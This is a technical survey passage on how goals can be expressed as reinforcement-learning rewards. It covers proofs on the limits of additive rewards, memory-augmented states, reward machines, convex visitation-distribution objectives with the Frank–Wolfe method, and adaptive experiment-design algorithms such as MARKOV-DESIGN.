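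The result on risk concerns the return of a whole run. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 5 and a gamble with a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5. A cautious designer might score each run by the square root of its return, which gives the safe option a score of 2.24 and the gamble an expected score of 1.66. The designer would want to adjust the per-step rewards so that they add up to those square roots.

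Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs the same way, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scaling factor. This also rules out logarithms, and in the two-site example the information from one site grew logarithmically with the number of readings.

"All conceivable runs" includes runs that the environment doesn't allow. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the restriction can disappear in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, but they reply that the designer would need to know the environment in detail and that the reward would not carry over to another one. A state with only one possible past is in effect a record of that past, so this exception is a special case of enlarging the state.

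The third family, called modal tasks, depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, the designer can work out which states have no way back and penalise them. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no real difference. This limitation is milder than the other two because it concerns whether a reward transfers between environments, not whether one exists.

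### What remains of the hypothesis

An earlier version of Skalse and Abate's paper was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. That claim is fair if the designer must reproduce a complete ranking of policies using a given set of states. Sutton's wording of the hypothesis does not specify what the reward may depend on. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and computes the reward from those observations. A ranger with a list of nests already counted could reward the drone only for new ones, and the sum of those rewards would be the correct survey score.

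In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence, including perception, language and social abilities, can arise from maximising reward. The proofs above don't contradict this, because maximising a simple reward in a rich environment might require all of these abilities even if many other goals can't be expressed as a reward. The claim is therefore little help to someone who wants one particular thing, such as a good survey.

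*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single-number reward is inadequate for building and aligning artificial general intelligence, and favours keeping objectives separate. Some readers thought it misrepresented *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, because that paper's central statement doesn't specify a single number. The follow-up post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* replies that Silver and colleagues define reward that way later in the paper.

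Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest thinking of rewards as a notation. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of policies that the rewards produce, so two different reward functions can mean the same thing, just as two sentences can. Suppose a runner training for a marathon adds a reward for every improvement on the previous day's time. This changes the goal, because the runner can now collect rewards forever by slowing down and speeding up again. A matching penalty for getting slower removes the loophole and leaves the original best plan in place.

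We can treat rewards as a notation and ask which goals they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Abel and Ho point out that standard rewards are easy to compute with because they work with dynamic programming, the backward calculation in the first section. Their paper organises earlier results and doesn't prove new ones. It also overstates a 2021 theorem by saying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. The theorem covers only some environments. For example, an environment with only one action has only one policy, so there is nothing to rank.

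### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 such notations. It counts one notation as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. It considers only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. Each of the following five notations can express a ranking that the other four cannot, so none is at least as expressive as any other.

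| Notation | Score of a policy | Example of a strength or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run | Cannot separate policies that differ only early in the run |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the run satisfies a logical formula, such as "never enter the marsh" | Cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order if the environment is deterministic |
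| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards that also depend on a small memory | Can reward only the first visit to a place, but a tiny change in policy cannot make the score jump |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | Can favour random choice for its own sake |
| Outer non-linear reward | A function of the expected discounted return | Can require a run to have at least a 50% probability, with no credit for more |

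An outer non-linear reward can also express the goal of spending half the time in each state, if time is discounted the same way as reward. The designer sets a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, then applies a function to the return that is highest when time is split evenly.

A more expressive notation allows any function that assigns a number to each run, and scores a policy by the expected value of that number. It still cannot express the 50% requirement in the table, because moving probability to a higher-scoring run always raises the expected value. A function of the visitation distribution can express it. Subramani and colleagues show that such functions are equivalent to functions of many expected returns, but the construction uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 40,000 rewards for 100 states and 4 actions. The most expressive notation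 is a direct ranking of all policies, which by definition can express any preference between policies.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive notations are intractable in general, but they don't prove it. They are probably right. With 100 states and 4 actions there are about 10^60 deterministic policies, and if the ranking can be anything, testing one policy gives no information about the others. Prajapat and colleagues' hardness result already applies to objectives that score runs with diminishing returns, a small subset of the objectives that a function on runs can describe.

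Additive rewards avoid this problem because policies share parts. In the camera and thermometer example, anyone who knows the values of three policies can use the equation to calculate the fourth policy's value. This makes planning easier, but it is also why Alice could not express her task with an additive reward.

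## Restoring additivity by giving the agent memory

The proofs in the previous section assume a fixed set of states. Many of them no longer apply if the designer redefines the state to include whatever part of the past the score depends on.

### The whole history as the state

The designer who wants a run to include both A and B could not express this with fixed rewards, because a visit to B had to earn the same reward after A as after another B. If the state is the list of places visited so far, AB and BB are different states, so the designer can give a reward of 1 for reaching AB or BA and 0 for reaching AA or BB.

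Mutti and colleagues describe the general construction for runs of T steps:

1. The new states are all possible histories of up to T steps.
2. The actions stay the same.
3. Each action extends the history by one step, with probabilities that depend only on the last original state in it.
4. A history of full length earns the score of the whole run, and every shorter history earns zero.

The sum of rewards along a run now has only one non-zero term, the run's score. Any trajectory-level reward (one number for a whole run) therefore becomes an ordinary additive reward, and Bellman's backward calculation works again. The designer can also split the score across steps, rewarding each step with the amount it adds to the score, so that a learning agent gets feedback before the run ends.

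Treating each history as a state greatly increases the number of states. With S original states and T steps, there are more than S^T histories. For 10 states and 20 steps, that is over 10^20, and a computer processing a billion per second would take about 3,200 years to go through them. A policy that depends only on the current state and time step needs a table of just 200 entries. Limits on movement reduce the number of histories somewhat. For example, the toy drone can follow only 17 of the 81 four-step sequences of its three areas.

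Planning is a bigger obstacle here than collecting data. Mutti and colleagues consider a learner that doesn't know the environment but has an exact planner. If the score is a weighted sum of known features, the learner's total shortfall over N runs grows at most in proportion to √N, with a constant that is polynomial in S and T. Having an exact planner is a strong assumption, since the planner has to search over histories.

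### Shorter records

For most scores, the agent can replace the full history with a shorter record, kept alongside the current state. The agent must be able to update this record using only the latest step, and the final record must determine the score. The objectives that Mutti and colleagues study depend only on how often a run visits each state, so the agent can keep the counts and discard the order. A coverage score doesn't depend on repeat visits either, so a list of the places already visited is enough.

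| Record | Scores it can handle | Possible records after 20 steps in 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Any score | 10^20 |
| Number of visits to each state | Entropy of the run, and any other score that ignores order | about 10 million |
| Set of visited states | Coverage | 1,023 |

The savings are large, but there can still be too many possible sets of visited cells to enumerate. A grid of 400 cells has about 10^120. Adding memory makes the reward additive but doesn't make the best route any easier to find, so some limit was to be expected from the hardness result of Prajapat and colleagues, which covers coverage scores.

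### Maxima, averages and other aggregates

For some scores, the agent needs to remember only one or two numbers. Suppose a chemist judges a search by the best compound it finds. The agent stores the best result so far, m, and replaces it with max(m, r) after each new result r. The reward at each step is the increase in m.

This record matters when results are random. Suppose the last test can be either a compound certain to score 6 or one that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. If m is 0, the certain compound is better because the gamble averages only 5. If m is 5, the gamble is better because the final maximum will be 5 or 10, which averages 7.5, compared with 6 for the certain compound. Without randomness, the agent could ignore m and aim for the highest later result, because a higher later result never lowers the overall maximum.

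*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a backward calculation that leaves the state unchanged. The method summarises the rewards still to come from each state by working back from the end of the run, combining each summary with the reward just before it. The ordinary discounted return is one case, and other scores need only a different update rule.

| Score | Summary of later rewards | Summary after adding an earlier reward r | Final calculation |
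|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s | r + γs | s |
| Discounted maximum | m | max(r, γm) | m |
| Mean | length n, sum s | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Variance | length n, sum s, sum of squares q | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

The last row also gives the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by its standard deviation. Tang and colleagues trained agents to divide a portfolio among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using market data from 2006 to 2021. Across five training runs, their method reached an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 in the test period. A method that gives the score in increments reached 0.48, and one based on an approximate per-step reward reached 0.29. But the standard deviations were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so five runs are too few to say which method is best.

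The backward calculation can also fail for averages. Suppose a run starts with a reward of 0 and reaches a state with two ways to finish: one step worth 4, or three steps worth 3 each. The single step has the higher mean from that state onward (4 against 3), but the three steps give the higher mean over the whole run (9/4 = 2.25 against 4/2 = 2). A calculation that keeps only the best continuation from each state would discard the three steps. An agent whose state included the number and sum of its past rewards would choose correctly. The backward calculation has the same problem with the Sharpe ratio, which contains a mean.

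Tang and colleagues point out that an early method for maximising the best reward swapped the maximum and the expectation, which can lead to wrong choices when outcomes are random. When the chemist already has a 5, that method values the gamble at max(5, 5) = 5 instead of 7.5, so it picks the certain 6. For random environments, they propose tracking the whole probability distribution of the summary, but leave a full study of this to future work. Their approach also excludes scores such as the median, which no summary of fixed size can track exactly.

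An aggregate that is easy to compute may still be the wrong one to optimise. In a simulated moon landing, Tang and colleagues subtracted the variance of the rewards from their discounted sum, a natural way to encourage steady behaviour. The lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because any landing, good or bad, produces a large reward or penalty that raises the variance.

### Subtasks and running totals

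In some tasks, the reward should depend on which parts are already done. A reward machine records this progress in a small set of machine states. As Subramani and colleagues define it, one rule updates the machine state after every step, and another sets the reward based on how the machine state changed. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state.

Suppose the drone has to photograph the forest and the marsh, in either order, and then return to the meadow. The machine needs five states: neither, forest only, marsh only, both, and finished. Pairing these with the three areas gives at most 15 combined states. The drone receives a reward of 1 when the machine moves from "both" to "finished". When the drone is over the meadow, it can now fly to the marsh if the machine is in "forest only" and to the forest if the machine is in "marsh only".

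The machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep a count that grows without limit. In an endless run, it could not always determine whether the drone had visited the forest more often than the marsh. Abel and Ho group reward machines with temporal logic. They list such goals as compatible with dynamic programming and able to express regular expressions, the patterns a finite machine can recognise.

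Other goals depend on the total reward of a run, but not in proportion to it. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, handle these by adding a running total, the stock, to the state. If γ is the discount factor and r the latest reward, the stock c changes at each step to

c′ = (c + r)/γ

Without discounting, the stock is its starting value plus the rewards so far. Dividing by γ when rewards are discounted keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

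This helps the cautious designer of the previous section, who wanted to score each run by the square root of its return. If the stock c starts at zero and there is no discounting, the designer can set the reward at each step to √(c + r) − √c, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. The agent's attitude to risk then depends on how much it has already collected. With nothing collected, it prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, as before. With 20 collected, it prefers the gamble, because the gamble averages ½√31 + ½√20 ≈ 5.02 and the certain option gives √25 = 5.

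The starting value of the stock can set a target. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, each apple an agent collects adds 1 to the stock c, and the final score is −|c|. If the stock starts at −3, the first three apples each raise the score by 1 and a fourth lowers it by 1, so the best policy collects exactly three. If the stock starts at −2, the best policy collects two.

They tested this on a 4 × 4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. They trained 30 agents independently and gave each one eight target returns between −8 and 7. The average return was within 0.15 of each target. In another test, the agents maximised the average return over the worst outcomes, and changing the share of outcomes that counted made the same trained agent more or less cautious. Sometimes the agent collected nothing, which was never a good result. Estimation errors made every action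 look equally good, so it moved at random while dividing by γ kept making its negative stock more negative, until no future reward could make up for it.

### Beliefs as memory in experiment design

In the two-site example, a reading's value depended on the readings before it. An experimenter can restore additivity by using the current belief as the state, meaning the probability distribution over the unknown quantity given all results so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each reading. The chain rule of information theory then splits the total information gain into one term per reading:

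I(y₁, …, yₙ; f) = I(y₁; f) + I(y₂; f | y₁) + … + I(yₙ; f | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the expected gain from one reading, given the earlier ones. If H(b) is the entropy of the belief b before a reading and b′ is the belief after it, the reward for that step is H(b) − H(b′). The step rewards again sum to the total reduction in entropy, because the intermediate entropies cancel.

At the two sites, the gains from alternating readings add up to the 1.648 nats of the even split. To summarize its belief here, the agent needs only the number of readings at each site, because the results don't affect the best next reading. With at most four readings, there are 15 possible pairs of counts.

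If travel takes time, the state must also include the scientist's location. The backward calculation then accounts for the reading that a crossing makes possible, so it finds the worthwhile crossing that the step-by-step rule missed.

In other experiments, the results themselves matter. Suppose exactly one of a pipe's eight segments has a leak, and each segment is equally likely to be the one. A test at a joint shows without error which side the leak is on. Three joints chosen in advance divide the pipe into four pieces, so the best fixed plan gains 2 bits and leaves two segments that could have the leak. An engineer who chooses each joint after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining stretch every time, gaining 3 bits and finding the leak in three tests. The belief is the stretch that could still contain the leak, and there are only 36 possible stretches. A test at the middle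 joint earns 1 bit the first time and nothing if the engineer repeats it, so the reward now reflects the test's real value.

A single result can also increase uncertainty. If a fault has a probability of 5% and an alarm raises this to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 1 bit and the reward is −0.71. Averaged over the possible results, the reward is never negative. If a designer replaces the negative rewards with zero, the intermediate entropies no longer cancel, and the sum overstates what the experiment has revealed.

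In many non-linear models, the belief has no short description, and calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation. The experimenter then needs an approximate belief, or a policy that takes the past settings and results directly as input. A reinforcement learning algorithm can train such a policy on simulated experiments, in which the program draws the unknown quantity from the prior and generates the results.

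### Goals outside any reward on histories

However much the agent remembers, a trajectory-level reward u gives a policy the score

J = Σ P(τ) u(τ)

where P(τ) is the probability that the policy produces the run τ. The score is linear in these probabilities. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, it scores the average of their two scores, which can't be higher than both.

The entropy of the average visitation distribution doesn't obey this rule. Consider runs of four steps between places A and B.

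| Policy | Possible runs | Average entropy of single runs | Entropy of the average distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | AAAA | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | BBBB | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then stay | AAAA or BBBB | 0 | 0.693 |
| Alternate | ABAB | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the last column, the coin toss scores higher than both of the policies it mixes, so no reward on histories can produce that ranking. This may not matter in practice if the agent can move freely between A and B, because rewarding the entropy of each run leads it to alternate, which also maximises the entropy of the average. But if its first move locks it into one place for the rest of the run, it must toss a fair coin to maximise the entropy of the average, and no reward on histories can make the toss the only best policy.

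Scoring the average has a limitation too, since it gives the coin toss and alternation the same score. Mutti and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which scoring actual runs makes it possible to rank runs but loses some of the rankings of policies that scoring the average allows.

Adding a running total, or stock, to the state still doesn't let a reward express every goal. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a goal for the distribution of returns can be turned into a reward on these augmented states only if it is an expected utility, meaning the average over runs of some function of the return. Suppose a designer wants returns of 0 and 1 equally often, and measures failure by how far probability would have to move to reach that target. A policy that always returns 0 misses the target by ½, as does one that always returns 1. A fair coin toss between the two policies meets the target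 exactly, but no expected utility can rank it above both of them.

Some goals that no reward can express still allow backward planning, if the planner keeps the whole distribution of returns. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of treating every nonzero chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. Their method can optimise this goal when runs have a fixed maximum length and no discounting. It can't optimise the equal mix of 0 and 1, because the best choice in one branch of a run depends on what the agent would do in the others.

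The designer can instead apply a non-linear function directly to the distribution over runs. Subramani and colleagues prove that, for memoryless policies, this is exactly as expressive as applying a function to the expected discounted number of times the agent makes each transition (a state, an action and the next state). Two memoryless policies with the same expected discounted counts also produce the same distribution over runs, so the designer can express the same objectives using the much shorter list of counts.

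## Objectives on the average distribution of visited states

No reward on histories can make a fair coin toss between two places the only best policy, even when that is the behaviour the designer wants. The designer can instead score the visitation distribution d directly. Here d gives the share of time for each pair of state and action, and the problem is to

maximise f(d) over all achievable d

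This is a general-utility objective, which reduces to the ordinary sum of rewards when f(d) = r·d. Most of the theory assumes that f is concave, meaning that the average of two distributions scores at least as high as the average of their scores. This case is usually called convex reinforcement learning because many papers minimise −f, which is convex.

A distribution is achievable if its shares are non-negative, add up to 1 and respect the environment's dynamics. Over a long run, the agent must leave each state as often as it enters it:

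Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These conditions are linear, so any weighted average of achievable distributions is also achievable. The designer can recover a policy from d by dividing d(s, a) by the total share of state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in s.

Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their state distributions. Suppose an agent makes two left-or-right moves and ends in one of three places, depending on how often it went right. One policy goes left first with probability 1/3. After a left it always goes left again, and after a right it goes either way with equal probability. A second policy swaps left and right, so it goes left first with probability 2/3. Both policies end in each place a third of the time. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that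 ends in the three places with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which is less even and so has lower entropy. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* uses a six-state example of this kind to prove that entropy is not concave in the policy. Maximizing entropy is a concave problem only when the search is over state distributions.

### Goals that fit

Many goals from the earlier sections have this form. In the table, d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. The last column gives the gradient of f, which measures how quickly the score rises as d(s) increases.

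| Goal | f(d) | Gradient at state s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Σ r(s)d(s) | r(s) |
| State entropy | −Σ d(s) ln d(s) | −ln d(s) − 1 |
| Imitating an expert with distribution d_E | −Σ (d(s) − d_E(s))² | 2(d_E(s) − d(s)) |
| Reward with a limit on average harm c | Σ r(s)d(s), if Σ c(s)d(s) is within the limit | r(s) − μc(s), for a penalty μ |
| D-optimal design | ln det M | φ(s)ᵀM⁻¹φ(s)/σ² |
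| A-optimal design | −trace M⁻¹ | φ(s)ᵀM⁻²φ(s)/σ² |

In the last two rows, M is the information per reading, (1/σ²) Σ d(s)φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, plus the prior precision divided by the number of readings. The gradient for D-optimal design is proportional to the remaining variance of the prediction at s, so the agent gains most by visiting states where its prediction is most uncertain.

In every row except the first, the gradient depends on d, so the value of spending more time in a state depends on where the agent already spends its time. For the limit on harm, this dependence comes through the penalty μ.

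### The Frank–Wolfe method

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method for problems of this shape in 1956. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, by Elad Hazan and colleagues, applied it to general functions of the visitation distribution, and later work on convex reinforcement learning builds on that paper. The method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate d for the current mixture of policies.
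2. Compute the gradient of f at d and use it as a temporary reward.
3. Find the best policy for that reward with any ordinary planner or learning algorithm.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply the older weights by 1 − η.

To use the mixture, the agent draws one policy according to the weights at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

Suppose an agent can divide its time between two states in any proportion, and the designer wants to maximize the entropy of the state distribution d. The first policy gives d = (0.9, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.325.

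| Round | Temporary rewards | Best policy | Weight η | New d | Entropy of new d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.895 and 1.303 | Always state 2 | 1/2 | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.688 |
| 2 | −0.201 and −0.402 | Always state 1 | 1/3 | (0.633, 0.367) | 0.657 |
| 3 | −0.543 and 0.003 | Always state 2 | 1/4 | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.692 |

Every policy that the planner returns is wrong on its own, because it stays in one state and so has an entropy of zero. After round 3, the mixture contains four equally weighted policies, which spend fractions 0.9, 0, 1 and 0 of their time in state 1. The average is 0.475, which gives the mixture an entropy close to the maximum of 0.693.

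Entropy fell in round 2 because a step of 1/3 towards a corner was too long for a mixture already close to even. Hazan and colleagues instead use a small constant step, chosen for the accuracy they want. For a smooth f, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best score grows like (1/ε) ln(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states.

Entropy is not smooth enough for that result. As d(s) approaches zero, −ln d(s) grows without limit, so a state that the agent has never visited would have an infinite reward. The paper adds a small constant σ inside the logarithm to keep the reward finite. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of states and roughly to 1/ε². For 100 states and an error of 0.1 nats, it is about 25 million rounds, each of which involves solving a planning problem. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision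 Processes* (2019) also smooths the entropy to deal with the unbounded gradient, although its objective concerns the visits in one actual run rather than an average over runs.

The bound is very pessimistic. In the experiments by Hazan and colleagues, agents spread over the reachable states within a small number of rounds. The hardest test was a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, with a 29-dimensional state. To estimate d, the researchers kept the robot's horizontal position and five random combinations of the other 27 state variables, then divided the resulting space into cells. Over 20 repetitions, as the mixture grew, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. The only comparison was with random actions, a weak baseline. The choice of cells also determines what counts as a new state.

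These experiments used a different objective from the one in the paper's title. The agents minimised the divergence of d from the uniform distribution, measured so that rarely visited states count heavily. For two states, the temporary reward is then 0.5/d(s). At d = (0.9, 0.1), the rewards are 0.556 and 5, so the less visited state gives nine times as much reward as the other.

### A game between rewards and policies

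Zahavy and colleagues describe the same process as a game. One algorithm, the cost player, sets the rewards, and another, the policy player, tries to maximise them. Their derivation starts from the fact that a convex function equals the highest of its tangent planes at every point. If g = −f is the function to minimise, then

g(d) = max over λ of [λ·d − g*(λ)]

Here λ is the slope of a plane and g*(λ) determines its height. For any λ, minimising λ·d is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ.

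The earlier wildlife survey, with its limit on average harm, illustrates the game. The cautious plan gave 5 nests and no disturbance, and the bold plan gave 10 nests and one disturbance, against an average limit of 0.5 disturbances. The best solution is to use each plan half the time, for an average of 7.5 nests. With a penalty of μ nests per disturbance, the bold plan scores 10 − μ and the cautious plan still scores 5, so the agent always chooses the bold plan when μ is below 5 and the cautious plan when μ is above 5. The cost player raises the penalty when average disturbance has been above the limit and lowers it when it has been below. The penalty stays near 5, and the agent's choices average out to an even mix of the two plans.

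Knowing the final penalty would not be enough, because the two plans tie when the penalty is exactly 5, and the agent then has no reason to mix them equally. Zahavy and colleagues therefore prove convergence for the average of all the policies in the game, not for the last one.

They bound the error of the averaged policy by the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's average regret is how much worse it did per round than the best single choice in hindsight. If both regrets shrink like 1/√K over K rounds, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The Frank–Wolfe method is the special case in which the cost player uses the gradient at the average of past policies and the policy player solves each problem completely. Zahavy and colleagues show that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 imitation algorithm is essentially this method.

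The policy player can also make just one update per round. In the paper's analysis, this lowers the number of samples from about 1/ε³ to 1/ε². The comparison assumes that the cost player already knows d, but estimating d also takes samples. The authors conjecture that reusing old data would preserve the advantage.

Changing rewards cause more trouble for deep learning agents. Such an agent often has one neural network that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. When the reward changes, the second network's predictions and the rewards stored with past experience are out of date. An engineer can recompute the stored rewards because the new reward is known, but the network's predictions still take time to adjust. Zahavy and colleagues prove that one algorithm for small environments can handle changing rewards, and they cite a similar result for a method closer to deep learning.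 They call the approach a heuristic for deep agents.

An engineer who saves only the latest network may end up with the wrong policy. In the two-state example, the last policy never visits state 1. Saving every network solves this but takes more storage. With smaller updates, a single randomised policy can settle near the right balance of visits to the two states.

The guarantees also depend on whether a convex function is being minimised or maximised. Zahavy and colleagues found that two popular methods, GAIL and DIAYN, do opposite things with the same function of several distributions. GAIL, an imitation method, minimises the difference between the agent's distribution and the expert's, which is a convex problem. DIAYN, which learns a set of distinct skills, maximises the difference between the skills' distributions, which is not a convex problem. With two skills and two places, it is optimal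 to assign one skill to each place, and swapping the assignments is equally good. Halfway between these two solutions, both skills split their time evenly between the places, so they are identical and get the worst score. Getting one policy to spread out is therefore an easier kind of problem than getting several policies to differ.

### MARKOV-DESIGN

An experimenter has a budget of T runs, cares about the data those runs produce, and rarely needs the average over infinitely many runs. Mutný and colleagues designed MARKOV-DESIGN for this situation. The experimenter knows how actions move the system from state to state, but not the quantity f that the readings measure.

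The algorithm keeps the problem small by minimising a criterion such as A- or D-optimality over visit frequencies instead of whole runs. On a grid of 256 sectors with four possible moves, a 64-step flight has up to 3 × 10³⁸ sequences of moves, but only 256 × 4 × 64 = 65,536 visit frequencies, even with a separate set for every step.

The Frank–Wolfe method finds the best distribution d* and a policy that produces it on average. Repeating that policy T times wastes runs because some will be alike by chance. Mutný and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which each run visits one of n unrelated places and the best policy chooses uniformly at random. Visiting every place at least once takes about n ln n runs on average. For 100 places, the exact average is 519 runs, whereas an experimenter who remembers earlier runs can visit them all in 100.

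MARKOV-DESIGN corrects for runs already made. After t runs with the average distribution d̂, the next run will make up 1/(t + 1) of the data, so the algorithm looks for the d that minimises

U( t/(t + 1) × d̂ + 1/(t + 1) × d )

where U is the design criterion. Suppose an even split between two places is best, and three runs have visited A, A and B. The past average is (2/3, 1/3) and the next run has a weight of 1/4. A run to B makes the total exactly even. Repeating the coin toss would send the agent back to A half the time.

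The paper compares four ways of choosing the next policy:

- The non-adaptive version repeats the optimal policy.
- TRACKING takes the mixture's component policies and runs whichever is furthest behind its intended share. It does not react to what happened during a run.
- EXACT solves the corrected problem in full before each run.
- ONE-STEP computes the gradient at the past average, solves a single planning problem and runs the result.

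ONE-STEP closely follows the calculation in the entropy table, including the weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but uses actual runs instead of the policies' averages.

No sequence of policies can beat the score of d* in expectation, so adaptation can only reach it faster. On small test grids with runs of 20 steps, the gap to the best score after T runs shrank like 1/T² for the adaptive methods and 1/√T for repetition. Ten times as many runs therefore cut the gap a hundredfold with the adaptive methods and about threefold with repetition. The paper's theory guarantees only roughly 1/√T for the adaptive methods. ONE-STEP beat EXACT when there were few runs, although it does less computation.

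In the ecology experiment, which used the D criterion, a simulated drone made 128 flights of 64 steps over 256 sectors to estimate where the African trees grow. Tree counts vary most where trees are common, so the noise in each sector depends on the abundance the drone is measuring. One version of the experiment assumed a fixed upper limit on the noise, and another updated the noise estimate after every flight. The adaptive methods did best in both versions, and updating the noise estimate made them converge faster.

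The drug study had 128 simulated patients and 128 possible sampling times, with at least three time steps between samples. Each state combines the current time, the number of samples taken (at most five) and the time since the last one, which gives 128 × 5 × 3 = 1,920 states. The rates at which the drug moves through the body were unknown, so the algorithm minimised the A criterion for the worst rates within a given range. It placed most samples early, when the drug's concentration was high compared with the noise. TRACKING worked very well here, probably because the mixture contained clearly different schedules.

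The reported curves show the distance to the best possible value of the design criterion, as a median over 20 repetitions. They are good evidence that the algorithm optimises its objective, but they do not show whether the objective leads to better maps of real trees or better estimates from real patients.

### Planning for the best setting

Sometimes the experimenter only needs to find the best setting of a system. Folch and colleagues adapt the same approach to Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to search for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to measure.

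The algorithm first lists the settings that could still be the best. Suppose the plausible range of outputs is 4 to 6 for setting A, 5 to 9 for B and 1 to 3 for C. C can't be the best because its upper limit is below B's lower limit. The algorithm then plans visits that reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about the difference between any two candidates. Measuring C is now useful only if it gives information about A or B, or if C lies on the way to a useful measurement.

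Folch and colleagues replan after every step, counting the states already visited in this run and earlier ones. Although each plan is memoryless, the sequence of plans depends on the history. This avoids the enormous table of histories from the previous section. They planned more than a hundred steps ahead, and on discrete problems the calculation took a few seconds.

Each test was run 25 times. The planning method did better than the alternatives on a simulated chemical reactor, with ten episodes of ten measurements, where the time the chemicals spent in the reactor could not decrease within an episode. In a simulated search for the worst pollution in Lake Ypacaraí in Paraguay, it identified the right location in about half the runs by the second 50-step episode. It also improved the tuning of a simulated laser in which larger changes of setting produced noisier readings. On standard test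 functions with simple limits on movement, specialised heuristics often did just as well. The planning method's main advantage is that it can handle other kinds of restriction.

### Large state spaces and uncertain objectives

Most guarantees for these methods apply to environments small enough to list every state. With a million states, the agent has to estimate a million shares before it can compute a temporary reward. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, reduce this problem by assuming that known features describe the transitions:

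P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

Here φ and ψ are lists of features, and M is now an unknown matrix of coefficients. With 20 features in each list, the agent has to learn 400 numbers, however many states there are.

Lin and colleagues' method, OCUPO, estimates the transitions and the current visitation distribution, uses the objective's gradient as a temporary reward, and adds a bonus for poorly known regions. It then changes the policy slightly instead of replacing it. Lin and colleagues reject standard value-based methods because those methods look for a single best action in each state, and the best policy may have to be random. Zahavy and colleagues can still allow such methods because they mix the resulting policies.

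If every update uses only fresh runs, the number of runs needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁴. Reusing old runs reduces this to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies, so halving the error takes 4 times as many runs instead of 16. Old runs came from old policies and do not show where the current policy goes, so Lin and colleagues use a series of regressions to estimate the current policy's distribution of visited states from past transitions. Both rates match results for ordinary rewards under similar assumptions.

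This theory assumes that the temporary reward for a state and action depends only on the share of time spent on that pair, which limits its use in experiment design. The assumption holds for entropy and for two unrelated measurement sites. It fails for the African trees, because measuring one hillside also gives information about similar ones. The result extends to rewards that depend on the shares of several pairs, but the guarantee weakens as the number of pairs grows.

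All of these methods take f as given. A designer who is unsure about f can instead maximise the worst score over a set of possible objectives. For ordinary rewards, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if the set of possible rewards is convex and compact (closed and bounded), an unchanging memoryless policy can achieve the best worst-case score, even when compared with policies that remember the past and observe their rewards.

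The set of possible rewards must be convex here. Suppose one of two places gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. An agent that observes its rewards soon learns this and averages almost 1. A memoryless agent can guarantee only 1/2, by splitting its time equally. If the set also includes every blend of the two possibilities, both places might give 1/2, and then no agent can guarantee more than 1/2. A memoryless agent's guaranteed average is the smaller of its two shares of time, which is a concave function of d.

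*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to uncertain functions of the visitation distribution. Its first algorithm alternates between finding a worse objective and improving the policy against it. If the search for the worst objective is strongly concave, the algorithm converges to a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, though a better policy may exist.

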